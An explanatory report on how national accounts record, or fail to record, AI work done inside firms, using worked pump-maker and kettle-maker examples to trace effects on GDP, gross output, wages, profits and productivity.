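# Why AI work done inside firms may not appear in official economic statistics

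## What does it mean for AI work to be invisible in economic statistics?

National accounts are the system of tables from which governments calculate gross domestic product (GDP), productivity and other measures. They are based mostly on transactions, in which statisticians can record the price a buyer paid. Much of the work that AI models do inside companies involves no such sale. For example, an employee gives a model a contract or a customer complaint, the model returns a draft, and the firm uses the draft to make what it sells. Economists disagree about how much of this work official figures can show.

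Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps used to pay a law firm to review its supplier contracts and employed a paralegal to draft routine agreements. It stopped using the law firm for these reviews, and when the paralegal left for another job, it did not hire a replacement. An AI model, on a monthly subscription, now does both jobs. The company sells as many pumps as before, at the same price. Which official figures change?

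The law firm's revenue falls, and the AI provider's rises, probably by much less. The pump maker's profits go up, and it has one fewer employee, though nobody lost a job. Official statistics don't count how many contracts the company reviews, even if it now reviews more than ever.

### The pump maker in the national accounts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the country's national accounts. Its handbook chapter *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) defines GDP as the market value of what an economy produces in a given period and describes three ways to calculate it.

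One way to measure GDP is by production. A producer's gross output is the value of everything it makes, which for the pump maker is roughly its sales. Its intermediate consumption is what it buys and uses up in production, such as steel, electricity, the law firm's services and the AI subscription. Gross output minus intermediate consumption is value added, and the sum of value added over all producers is GDP (after an adjustment, in some countries' accounts, for taxes and subsidies on products). The subtraction prevents double counting, because the price of a pump already covers the lawyer's fee. In 2007, according to BEA, US gross output was $26.2 trillion and GDP was $14.5 trillion. The difference of $11.7 trillion was intermediate consumption, which includes law firms' bills to manufacturers.

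GDP is also the sum of spending by final users: household consumption, investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. The pumps are counted in this sum when customers install them. The contract review was never counted, whether a lawyer, a paralegal or a model did it, because the company used it up in running its business.

The remaining method adds up income, which consists of employees' pay, taxes on production less subsidies, depreciation, and a profit-like remainder called operating surplus. The paralegal's salary drops out of pay, and operating surplus rises. All three totals should agree in principle, but their sources differ. BEA (2026) reports that it forces the production and spending totals to match and publishes the gap between spending and income as a "statistical discrepancy".

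All of this is in current dollars. To convert dollars to quantities, statisticians divide by a price index called a deflator. If a law firm's receipts stay flat while the index for legal fees rises 5 percent, they infer that it did about 5 percent less legal work. Better quality is supposed to count as more quantity, so a deflator should fall when buyers get more for the same money. On the income side, BEA publishes an inflation-adjusted total but no inflation-adjusted figures for its components, so there is no quantity series for profit, where much of the pump maker's saving ends up.

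Two productivity measures build on these quantities. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked, and it rises at the pump maker, which now makes the same pumps with fewer hours. (It may fall at the law firm for a while, if the firm keeps all its lawyers on less work.) Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, give the standard calculation for an industry, which in words is:

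total factor productivity growth = growth of real output − the sum, over labour, capital and purchased inputs, of (share of cost × growth of that input)

For the pump maker, output is flat, labour and legal services are down and purchases of AI are up a little, so the remainder is positive. The official figures include the gain from the AI model, but only as a remainder, which does not show what caused it.

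### Four senses of "invisible"

People who call AI work invisible may mean that statisticians count no output for it, that they count it but cannot trace it to AI, that they measure its quantity or quality incorrectly, or that they record it too late to be useful. Each claim depends on different evidence, so this report examines them separately in the questions that follow.

Under a rule that long predates AI, national accountants don't count most services that a firm performs for itself as output. The model's contract reviews therefore have no entry. The paralegal's drafting had none either, though the paralegal's salary did. The law firm's reviews had an entry because the law firm sold them. So part of what disappears in this case is a record that existed only because the company had bought the work from another firm.

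Firms may also use AI for work that nobody did before. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output*, one of the boldest arguments for hidden AI output, gives the example of a literature review whose cost falls from $2,000 to $2, so that people run one before every project. The pump maker might likewise have the model read every purchase order, which it would never have paid a lawyer to do. Statisticians would record only the cost of the tokens, the fragments of text by which AI providers bill.

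Brookings' *Counting AI*, a set of proposals for US statistics, recommends that the national accounts record an insurer's AI claims processing as a service input "even if internal", with an estimated value if the insurer built the tool itself. If the firm uses up the service immediately, the accounts would count that value as both output and an input, so GDP would not change. The benefit would be knowing which industries depend on AI.

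Other AI work is included in the totals but can't be separated out. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) describe a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100, so its value added is $75. They write that any effect the generator had on the company's productivity should be in its operating surplus, but is "not separately identifiable". An analyst looking at a high surplus could not tell whether it came from the AI tool or from strong sales.

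Purchases of AI are hardly easier to trace. Supply and use tables show which industries make each product and who uses it. Highfill and colleagues point out that the American tables, which cover thousands of products, have three categories for powered circular saw blades for woodworking, one for engineering services, and none for AI alone. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, add that existing surveys tend to group AI services with other software, and that some AI comes inside products such as Microsoft 365, so its use hardly shows as an input. BEA is exploring a satellite account for AI production, which would measure it separately and leave headline GDP unchanged. That would help measure the companies that make AI, but the pump maker's saving would still be included in its overall profits.

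AI work can also be mismeasured, when statistics record spending correctly but get the quantity of output wrong. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the price of AI output at a fixed level of capability falls by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar buys roughly sixteen times as much as it did a year earlier. Statistical agencies regard price declines of 20 to 30 percent as outliers. The paper estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by a little over 140 percent in both 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent.

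These numbers are startling, but they measure what AI systems can produce rather than what users gain. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor, argues that beyond some level, extra speed and power may be worth less and less to a user, as they might be to a pump maker whose contracts are already in order. Korinek and McKelvey concede that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that if every quality gain passed straight through to final output, it would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, which they call an upper bound. They do not claim that mismeasured AI materially changes the headline figures today.

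One reason is that most AI is an intermediate input. A more accurate price index would raise the measured real output of AI providers, but it would also raise the measured inputs of the firms that use AI, which would lower their measured productivity growth. Much of the correction would therefore shift productivity growth between industries without adding to the total.

Delay is a separate problem, and it affects detailed statistics more than headline figures. BEA publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, filling gaps in the data with past trends and judgment. It revises the figures over the next two months, again each year, and more thoroughly about every five years. The use table would show whether pump makers as a group had stopped using law firms, but BEA typically starts from previously published tables and scales them to fit newer totals. A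 fall in law firms' total receipts would therefore show up fairly soon, while it might take much longer to find out which customers had left.

According to BEA's handbook, estimates that arrive too late for their intended use "are not relevant". New questions on government surveys would help eventually, but Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, expect that collecting data to isolate AI production would take many years. Coyle and Poquiz think conventional statistics will show an AI transformation "only with long lags".

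### The claim

In-house AI substitution is when a firm uses AI instead of its own staff or an outside supplier to do work the firm itself needs. At most, the accounting rules support the claim that official statistics may reflect this substitution only in hiring, purchases and profits, without measuring how much work the AI did or what that work was worth.

However, if the pump maker's competitors make the same savings, they may all cut prices, and part of the gain then goes to customers instead of profits. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Across industries, more intensive use of AI was associated with lower prices for purchasers, partly through lower labour and materials costs. This is only an association. Official statistics also don't identify AI as the source of a lower pump price, just as they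 don't for a higher profit.

GDP can still be right by its own definition. It is meant to count what reaches final users, and contract review reaches them only as an input to a pump. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a firm that replaces a $10,000 outside service with $10 of tokens. The supplier loses a sale, but the buyer's value added rises by the $9,990 it saves. If the buyer sells the same goods at the same price, final spending and GDP are unchanged, so SemiAnalysis's conclusion that GDP falls by $9,990 does not follow. GDP could change later, depending on whether the supplier's former staff find other work.

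The essay's argument is better supported by another of its examples, a basic will whose price drops from $150 to 50 cents. A household that pays a lawyer for a will is a final user, so consumer spending on legal services falls when the household uses AI instead. This conclusion does not hold for the firm, though the similarity between the two cases makes it easy to assume that it does.

The claim also does not imply that a great deal of hidden work exists. SemiAnalysis puts the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or assist with at $1.5 trillion, but the essay warns against reading this figure as missing output. If official statistics cannot register in-house AI work, the absence of a visible effect in them is equally consistent with a large effect and with none. Anyone who argues for a large effect needs other evidence, for instance that firms which adopted AI cut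 their legal bills or left posts unfilled while similar firms did not.

Two older complaints about GDP are that it omits free services to consumers, such as unpaid chatbots, and housework, which national accountants exclude by convention. Households use both directly, and counting them would make GDP larger. Nakamura and colleagues estimated that including free content of all kinds, from television to chatbots, would have raised US real GDP growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025. By contrast, counting the free AI that a firm uses would change the firm's measured inputs but not its value added, so it would have no direct effect on GDP.

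## How do national accounts record work a firm does for itself?

The pump maker's contract reviews have no entry because of a rule in the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international manual for compiling GDP and related tables. The latest edition, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition. In mid-2026 it was still available only in pre-edited form on the UN's web page, *The System of National Accounts (SNA)*, and the IMF's *SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026) gives 2029–30 as the target for countries to adopt it. The delay makes little difference for self-supplied work, which a firm does for its own use and does not sell, because late drafts of the relevant chapters keep the old rules with small changes of wording.

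### Where output begins

Statisticians measure output one establishment at a time. The United Nations' draft chapter *Enterprises, establishments and industries* defines an establishment as a firm, or part of a firm, at a single location where one activity accounts for all or most of the value added. This is usually a workplace such as a factory, shop, clinic or office. The pump maker is a single establishment because it has one plant and one line of business.

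*Production account*, the United Nations' draft chapter on output, excludes from output anything an establishment both produces and consumes. It makes exceptions for capital formation, which covers lasting assets (such as software a firm writes for itself) and additions to inventories, and for own final consumption, such as maize that a farming household grows and eats.

In one of the UN's examples, a pottery makes unglazed china, then glazes it before selling it. Statisticians don't count the unglazed china as output because its value is already included in the value of the finished china. Pieces that are still unglazed at the end of the year do count, as an addition to inventories. The pump maker can't store a contract review in the same way, so the inventory exception doesn't apply to it.

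Contract review still counts as production when a firm does it for itself. Under the SNA, a firm can produce a service for itself as long as someone else could have done the work, and a law firm used to review these contracts. Services used up in making something for sale also fall inside the production boundary, the limit of what GDP covers.

### Ancillary activities

Much office work is also classed as ancillary activity, which means support services that a firm provides to itself so that its main business can run. The United Nations lists keeping records and accounts, on paper or on computers; communications; purchasing; hiring, training, managing and paying employees; storage and transport; promoting sales; and cleaning, maintenance, repair and security. Almost any firm needs such services. They are for use inside the firm, and their value is likely to be small compared with that of the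 main activity.

Not everything a firm produces for its own use counts as an ancillary activity. A dairy's milk production doesn't, even if the dairy turns all the milk into butter, because few other kinds of business need milk as an input and the milk becomes part of the product. Building one's own machinery and doing one's own research don't count either, since they are not common in firms of every kind and size. Legal work is not on the UN's list of ancillary activities, though checking supplier contracts is close to purchasing, which is on the list. For a single-site firm the classification makes no practical difference, because the general rule already excludes from output any service used up by the establishment that produces it.

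When an establishment does its own ancillary work, statisticians record neither the output of that work nor its use. They treat all the inputs as inputs into the main activity. If a pump maker does its own legal work, for example, they count the paralegal's salary and the AI subscription as part of the cost of making pumps, along with the machinists' wages and the steel. They therefore cannot work out the value added of the legal work separately from that of the pumps.

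If other manufacturers paid to use the pump maker's AI review system, national accounts would record the service sold to them as output of a secondary product. The accounts would still record no output for the pump maker's use of the system on its own contracts, even though the model might be doing the same work in both cases.

### The same work in a different building

The treatment can also change when a firm moves its support staff. Large companies often centralise purchasing, accounts or computing in a head office away from their plants. The United Nations says it "may be desirable and useful" to treat such a unit as an establishment if its accounts are readily available or it is in a different place from the establishments it serves. Statisticians then classify the unit by what it does and record its services as output. They count that output as intermediate consumption of the plants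 it serves, divided among them in proportion to, say, their employment. But the UN advises against "extraordinary efforts" to create such units where the data are lacking, so the treatment depends partly on how a company keeps its accounts.

Suppose the pump maker has grown and now sells $10 million of pumps a year. It employs two lawyers, who cost $160,000 in pay and $40,000 in purchased services and have no equipment of their own. The company could put them in the factory or in an office across town that statisticians treat as a separate establishment.

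| | Lawyers in the factory | Separate office: factory | Separate office: legal unit | Separate office: total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gross output | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $200,000 | $10,200,000 |
| Intermediate consumption | $6,000,000 | $6,160,000 | $40,000 | $6,200,000 |
| Value added | $4,000,000 | $3,840,000 | $160,000 | $4,000,000 |

The lawyers' work and the company's value added are the same in both arrangements. With a separate office, though, the accounts record $200,000 of legal services, and $160,000 of value added moves from pump manufacturing to the legal industry.

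Now one lawyer leaves, and the company buys a $10,000 AI subscription instead of hiring a replacement. The office reviews as many contracts as before. Because statisticians value a support unit's output by adding up its costs, including the cost of any capital, the office's recorded output in current dollars falls from $200,000 to $130,000. In the separate office the AI work does have an entry, but it looks like a 35 percent decline in legal services. (For things a firm makes for its own final use, the SNA prefers the market price of similar products and uses costs only when there isn't a reliable one. Support units go straight to costs.)

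If the company then closed the office and moved the remaining lawyer to the factory, the other $130,000 would disappear from gross output as well. It seems plausible that firms would make a similar change with AI, replacing a shared accounts department with software that each plant's own staff operate. A fall in recorded support services could therefore mean that firms need less of this work, that they get it more cheaply, or only that they have moved it.

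### The European rule

Statistical offices in the European Union follow their own version of the manual, the European System of Accounts (ESA 2010), which the European Union (2013) made law. Its basic rule is the same. Statisticians don't record goods and services that an establishment produces and consumes within one accounting period, either as output or as intermediate consumption. (The European term for an establishment is a "local kind-of-activity unit".)

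The law gives ten examples of ancillary activities: purchasing, sales, marketing, accounting, data processing, transport, storage, maintenance, cleaning and security. The first five are largely office work, for which firms now use AI models to draft messages, prepare reports, sort invoices and analyse data. The law also notes that firms can do such work themselves or buy it from specialists. When a company stops buying bookkeeping and does it in-house, a recorded service disappears from the national accounts, whether a new clerk or an AI model does the work.

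The European rule on separate offices is stricter than the SNA's. Ancillary work stays in the industry of the establishment it serves, even if it takes place in another region. Statisticians still assign it to the region where the staff are, because otherwise they would understate the economies of regions with many head offices. If the pump maker were in France, with its lawyers in Paris and its factory in Lyon, the lawyers' work would count towards the Paris region's economy but remain part of pump manufacturing. The accounts would have no separate legal unit like the one in the table above.

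Inputs are no easier to identify. The European Commission's *Transactions in products and non-produced assets* counts purchases for ancillary activities as intermediate consumption, where statisticians do not distinguish them from purchases for the main activity. Even an accurate total for the pump industry's software spending would not show how much went on contract review and how much on designing pumps.

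### Why accountants leave it out

The UN says ancillary work is an integral part of a firm's main activity because the firm does it only to support that activity. Recording it separately would also be difficult, because no transaction takes place and so there is no invoice to collect or price to observe. The law firm's old fee, the paralegal's salary and the AI subscription would give three very different values for one contract review.

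The UN describes a similar difficulty with firms that carry out successive stages of production, such as a clay pit combined with a brickworks. Statisticians have to impute a value for clay that nobody sold and decide how much of the profit on the bricks belongs to the pit. The UN still recommends separate establishments when the stages belong to different broad industries, as mining and manufacturing do. Legal services and manufacturing are also different broad industries, so the lack of a price cannot fully explain why ancillary work is left out. It probably matters more that every firm does some ancillary work, usually in small amounts and mixed up with its other work.

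The convention also does not affect the totals, since an entry for the reviews would cancel out in value added. Statisticians who produce GDP therefore have little reason to ask every manufacturer to estimate what its paperwork is worth.

The United Nations acknowledges that this convention makes it harder to understand how production is changing, because it is difficult to find out how much ancillary output there is, how many people produce it and what resources they use. The UN says this may be "a serious disadvantage" when studying the effect of information technology on productivity, since processing and communicating information are typical ancillary activities. That description fits AI models at least as well as the computers the drafters had in mind.

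To remedy this, the UN suggests a thematic account, its new name for a satellite account, which would estimate all activity of one type, whether or not it is ancillary. An account of AI use would need to cover firms that use AI for their own work. BEA's proposed account of AI production would not cover them.

According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* on the revised manual's production chapter, expert groups had recommended adding guidance on AI there, but the drafters overlooked this, probably because they assumed another chapter covered the subject. None of the changes proposed in that consultation would have altered the rule on goods and services that an establishment uses itself.

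### How far the comparison with housework goes

In-house AI work may resemble unpaid housework, which national accounts also leave out. The United Nations gives three reasons for excluding housework. First, it is self-contained, because a decision to produce a meal is also a decision to consume it, and it has limited effects on the rest of the economy. Second, it typically has no suitable market price. Third, an imputed value would not affect the economy as money payments do. If people cooked more at home, for example, tax revenue and the exchange rate would not change. Counting housework as production would also make almost every adult economically active, so unemployment would disappear from the statistics.

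The argument about prices applies to contract review as well as to housework. So does half of the first argument, since the pump maker can't review a contract and decide later whether to sell the review. The other half doesn't apply, because a firm's support work is connected to the rest of the economy. The paralegal earned a salary, paid tax on it and counted as employed, and the accounts recorded the salary as part of the cost of making pumps. Unlike housework, the paralegal's drafting was inside the production boundary, and the only thing missing was a separate entry for its output.

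The closer parallel is a household that employs a cleaner. The SNA counts the services of paid domestic staff, but not cleaning the family does itself. When AI replaces a company's paralegal, the recorded costs shrink in a similar way. A salary that appeared in pay, tax and employment figures is replaced by a subscription, or by little more than an electricity bill if the company runs a free model on computers it already owns. The work is still within the production boundary, but most of the costs that made it different from housework are gone.

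### The argument over the unit

All these rules depend on the establishment, and national accountants no longer agree that it is the right unit. The United Nations discusses the disagreement in two new paragraphs. Firms have changed how they organise production, and several countries already base their supply and use tables on other units, including whole enterprises and groups of enterprises. Statistical offices are also replacing surveys with administrative records, which usually describe a legal entity rather than a workplace. Users increasingly want to connect data on production with data on income and finance.

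*The research agenda for the post 2025 SNA* (2023), written by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts for the experts advising on the revision, questions the two original reasons for using the establishment as a statistical unit. The first was that source data came from establishments, which is no longer true where offices collect data from enterprises. The second was that input-output tables, which trace how industries use one another's products, were meant to follow physical processes as closely as possible. Economists now build those tables around industries more than processes, and the working group finds it "less clear" why the SNA should keep the concept.

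The experts could not agree on a replacement, so the 2025 edition keeps the establishment as the unit and leaves the question for research. In the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* on the chapter about units, one respondent questioned whether the manual needed to discuss the question at all. If statisticians applied the present output rule to whole enterprises, they would treat the pump maker's legal office and factory as one producer, and the $200,000 of legal services in the table would disappear. But enterprise data would be easier to match with company accounts and tax records, which might help researchers see how a firm's payroll and purchases change after it adopts AI.

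## What happens to GDP when AI replaces an employee or a supplier?

If AI takes over work inside a company and the company's sales don't change, GDP usually doesn't change either. Wages, profits and other firms' sales do change, and how they change depends on whether the company used to pay an employee or a supplier. Highfill and colleagues used small invented economies to show how BEA records AI purchases, but deliberately left out effects on employment and productivity, which a similar example can include.

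Suppose a company makes kettles and sells them to households for 1,000 a year (amounts are in millions of dollars). It spends 300 on materials and 100 on an outside accounting firm. It pays 100 to its own customer support team and 300 to its other staff, and keeps the remaining 200 as profit. For simplicity, assume that its suppliers buy nothing from anyone else.

The kettle maker has sales of 1,000 and purchases of 400, so its value added is 600. The suppliers' sales of 400 are all value added, so GDP is 1,000, which is also what households spend. Gross output is 1,400 because it counts the suppliers' sales as well as the kettles.

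### Replacing the support team or the accounting firm

Now an AI provider in the same country, which also buys nothing from other firms, offers a service that can do either job for 10.

If the company replaces its support team with AI, wages fall from 400 to 300, purchases rise from 400 to 410, and profit rises from 200 to 290. Households still spend 1,000 on kettles, so GDP is still 1,000. Gross output rises to 1,410 because the AI provider's sale of 10 counts as output, whereas the support team's work was never counted as separate output.

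If the company replaces the accounting firm instead, its purchases fall from 400 to 310, and profit again rises to 290. GDP is still 1,000, but gross output falls to 1,310 because a sale of 10 has replaced a sale of 100. The company's value added rises from 600 to 690, even though it makes no more kettles and employs the same people.

The table shows both results, followed by variations in which AI replaces the support team and one other thing changes.

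| | GDP | Gross output | Kettle maker's value added | Kettle maker's wages | Kettle maker's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| AI replaces the accounting firm | 1,000 | 1,310 | 690 | 400 | 290 |
| AI replaces the support team | 1,000 | 1,410 | 590 | 300 | 290 |
| … and customers get the saving | 910 | 1,320 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| … and the AI service is imported | 990 | 1,400 | 590 | 300 | 290 |
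| … and the team produces 100 elsewhere | 1,100 | 1,510 | 590 | 300 | 290 |
| … and AI does ten times the analysis for the same fee | 1,000 | 1,410 | 590 | 300 | 290 |
| … and the model is free, with 2 of extra electricity | 1,000 | 1,402 | 598 | 300 | 298 |

In SemiAnalysis's example of a firm that replaces an outside service with $10 of tokens, gross output also falls but GDP does not. The essay contrasts this with a case where the AI supplier charges as much as the old service did, and considers the output in that case still captured in the accounts. The equivalent in the kettle economy would be an accounting firm that buys the AI service for 10, lets its staff go and still bills 100. GDP would again be 1,000, but the extra 90 would go to the accounting firm's owners instead of the kettle maker's.

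SemiAnalysis also expects industry GDP figures to make AI vendors look like the source of the gains, while the industries that use AI seem to stagnate. That is roughly what happens when AI replaces the support team. The AI industry's value added rises by 10 and the kettle maker's falls by 10, even though the kettle maker's profit rises by 90. But when AI replaces the accounting firm, value added in kettle making grows by 15 percent, and accounting appears to have collapsed.

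### Changing one assumption at a time

Competition might force the kettle maker to pass the whole saving on to customers by cutting its prices by 9 percent. Its profit would then go back to 200. Households would pay 910 for the same kettles, so GDP in current dollars would fall to 910. Real GDP would stay the same if the deflator also fell by 9 percent. If the deflator missed the price cut altogether, statisticians would report that the economy had shrunk by 9 percent.

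Coyle and Poquiz argue that when AI automates scheduling, customer support and administration, measured output may fall even as people become better off, because the old, inefficient way of doing the work contributed to GDP. This seems too strong for support work inside firms. Support staff's pay counted towards GDP on the income side, but when AI replaces them, profit takes the place of that pay or prices fall. Real GDP then drops only if something else also happens, such as an error in the price index. Their example of a chatbot that assesses patients is more convincing where patients used to pay for the assessment themselves, since those payments were final spending.

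Imported AI lowers GDP a little. Households still spend 1,000 on kettles, but statisticians subtract the 10 paid to the foreign AI provider, which leaves 990. The 100 that the support team used to earn becomes 90 of domestic profit and 10 of income abroad.

In the provider's country, the same 10 is an export and adds to GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives the example of a foreign firm that uses Google's cloud on data centres in the United States. US accounts record the firm's purchase under exports of computer services. These exports ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11 percent more than a year earlier, though the total includes many services other than AI. When a kettle maker in England subscribes to an American AI service that runs in the US, the fee therefore counts as final spending in US GDP, whereas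 the same subscription bought by a kettle maker in Ohio is an intermediate input and cancels out.

So far the support team has been idle. If its members find other jobs producing 100 of something people buy, GDP rises to 1,100. In this example, that is the only way AI makes the economy bigger. The increase appears in whatever industry hires them, and it may take a while. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy expect AI to show up in national accounts first as spending, and expect gains that depend on reorganising firms and moving resources between them to come more slowly.

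Finally, suppose the AI service does ten times as much internal analysis as the team did, but its fee and the company's kettle sales stay the same. It might look for patterns in every complaint, where the team only sampled them. None of the figures change. If the provider charges by use and its bill rises tenfold to 100, gross output rises to 1,500 and the kettle maker's profit falls back to 200, but GDP is still 1,000. Giving the analysis its own entry wouldn't change GDP either, because the entry would cancel out. If the analysis eventually leads to better kettles that people pay more for, GDP will include the improvement when they buy them.

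Korinek and McKelvey propose a measure, "AI GDP", that would make AI more prominent. It treats the AI sector as a separate island that imports electricity and labour from the human economy and exports AI services to it. They estimate that the island's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. In the kettle economy, the island would export services worth 10. AI GDP is useful for tracking the size of the AI industry, but in current dollars it too would not show that the service had replaced a team that cost 100.

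### A free model on the company's own computers

Instead of buying an AI service, the kettle maker might run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on computers it already owns. Its only new cost might be 2 for electricity. Its wage bill would then fall by 100 and its profit would rise by 98, but no firm would record a sale of AI.

Another kettle maker might have hired too many people and dismiss its support team without replacing it with anything. Its wages would fall by 100 and its profit would rise by 100. The two companies' accounts would differ only by the 2 that the first company spends on electricity for AI, which its statistical return would combine with the power it uses to make kettles, so nobody could tell from these figures which company used AI.

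Free chatbots raise a similar problem when employees use them at work. Coyle and Poquiz calculate that only about 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for the standard subscription in May 2025. They don't say how many of the rest used it for work, but a firm whose employees used the free version would have had no purchase to report.

Companies' own accounts may not show the value of in-house AI either. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) points out that IAS 38, an international accounting standard, keeps most internally developed AI systems off balance sheets unless they meet strict criteria. If a firm has built a valuable model, investors may therefore see only past expenses in its accounts.

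AI work is more visible in the statistics when a company has to buy a computer to run its model. Suppose the kettle maker imports a server for 30 and uses it for three years. Leaving electricity aside, the purchase adds 30 to both investment and imports, which cancel out, so GDP is 1,000 in each of the three years. With an imported AI subscription at 10 a year, GDP would be 990 each year. In both cases the company pays 30 abroad over the three years for the same work, but total GDP over that period is 30 higher with the server.

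This happens because GDP is a gross measure, so it doesn't subtract the server's depreciation. If statisticians subtracted depreciation of 10 a year, both arrangements would give 990. The United Nations says value added should in principle be measured this way, since depreciation is a cost of production. It also keeps the gross measure, because depreciation is hard to estimate and analysts have long used gross figures. Moving from subscriptions to in-house servers could therefore raise GDP slightly without anyone producing more.

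Statisticians also have to record the server as an investment. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may misclassify servers with AI chips as intermediate inputs. If that happened here, measured GDP in the year of purchase would be 970. Imports of this kind are large at the national level. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points once technology imports are subtracted.

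### From wages to profits

Income moves from workers to owners whichever job the AI service takes over. If the kettle maker's suppliers pay out all their revenue as wages and the AI provider keeps its 10 as profit, wages fall from 800 to 700 of the 1,000 in GDP. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, therefore drops from 80 to 70 percent.

If the kettle maker passes the saving on to customers, wages are 700 out of a GDP of 910, or 77 percent. The same number of people have lost their jobs, but the labour share has fallen by only 3 points, so it is a poor measure of displacement in industries where competition is strong.

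It can also mislead about who has lost work. When AI replaces the accounting firm, that firm's employees lose their wages, but the kettle maker's own labour share falls from 67 to 58 percent even though it hasn't dismissed anyone or cut anyone's pay.

Korinek and McKelvey worry about this shift's effect on public finances, since rich countries depend heavily on taxes on income and payrolls. In the kettle economy, taxable wages fall by 100 and profits, including the AI provider's, rise by 100. The government's revenue would fall if it taxed profits more lightly than wages.

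Coyle and Poquiz recommend watching the labour share, because when AI takes over a task the value of the work tends to stay within the firm. In the United States, it has reached a record low. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers get less than half of national income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the share at 52.9 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. (The bureau's figure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labour.)

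These figures fit the example, but they also fit many other explanations. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that the labor share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. The decline therefore began two decades before firms could use a chatbot to answer customers.

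Profits have a similar history. Baker (2026) calculates in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that after-tax profits were 12.2 percent of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7 percent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000. The largest increase he lists is in fossil fuels, where profits rose 590 percent between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026. Office automation seems unlikely to explain much of that. Profits on computers and electronic products rose 303 percent, but at least some of that probably came from selling equipment to AI companies rather than from using AI to save on staff.

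### Why large displacement would affect productivity

Suppose everyone in the kettle economy earns $50 an hour. Before AI, wages of $800 million pay for 16 million hours of work, and each hour produces $62.50 of GDP. Without the support team, 14 million hours produce the same GDP, or about $71.40 an hour. Labour productivity rises by 14 percent, and it rises by the same amount if the accounting firm's staff lose their jobs instead.

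Statisticians can calculate output per hour without knowing anything about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics derives business output from GDP by leaving out government, nonprofit institutions and households. It gets most of its data on hours from a monthly survey of employers' payrolls. If AI replaces many people who then stop working, and firms still sell as much as before, output per hour has to rise.

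Measured productivity growth limits how much in-house AI substitution official statistics could miss. If AI eliminated 5 percent of all working hours within a year and output held steady, that alone would raise productivity by more than 5 percent. Productivity actually rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics, in *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026), makes a related argument against predictions of mass unemployment, which it says would require huge productivity gains from AI.

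Sales might fall, though, because the support team's members were also customers and may stop buying kettles. If sales fell by a tenth and the remaining staff worked a tenth fewer hours, GDP would be 900. Productivity would still be 14 percent higher than before AI, because each kettle would still take less labour. The damage would then be obvious from GDP and employment.

Displacement would be easier to miss if people quickly found worse jobs. Suppose the whole support team moves into poorly paid work that adds only 20 to GDP. Total hours return to 16 million, GDP is 1,020, and productivity is just 2 percent higher than before AI. An eighth of all working hours would have moved to different jobs, but productivity growth would look like that of an ordinary year. Payroll data would show the support jobs disappearing and the new ones appearing, but only when broken down by industry or occupation.

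Measured productivity also depends on price statistics. If the kettle maker cut its prices by 9 percent and the deflator did not capture the cut, measured productivity would rise by 4 percent instead of 14. But if sales held steady, prices were measured accurately and hours fell sharply, productivity could not stay flat.

Productivity figures for individual industries are a much less reliable guide to where AI is doing the work. When AI replaces the accounting firm, the kettle maker's value added per hour rises by 15 percent, although its employees do the same work as before. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its quarterly manufacturing figures on the value of production, after removing sales between manufacturers, rather than on value added. By that measure, the kettle maker still produces 1,000 in the same hours, so its productivity doesn't change. Both measures are reasonable, but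 neither shows that AI took over the accounting.

The figures also don't show why productivity rose. The bureau says its measure reflects the combined effects of technology, investment, managerial skill, how fully firms use their capacity, and much else. In early 2026 the US Labor Department cut its estimate of job gains in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fortune (2026) observed that productivity should surge, since the economy had kept growing with so few new workers. Dividing the same output by fewer workers gives higher productivity, whether or not any firm used AI.

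Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth" because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment fell. He may be right, but he also thought that earlier job cuts in these industries were probably a correction for overhiring during the pandemic. As with the two kettle makers, a firm still shedding surplus staff would show the same rise in output and fall in employment as one that had replaced staff with AI.

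## When does AI work inside a firm count as investment?

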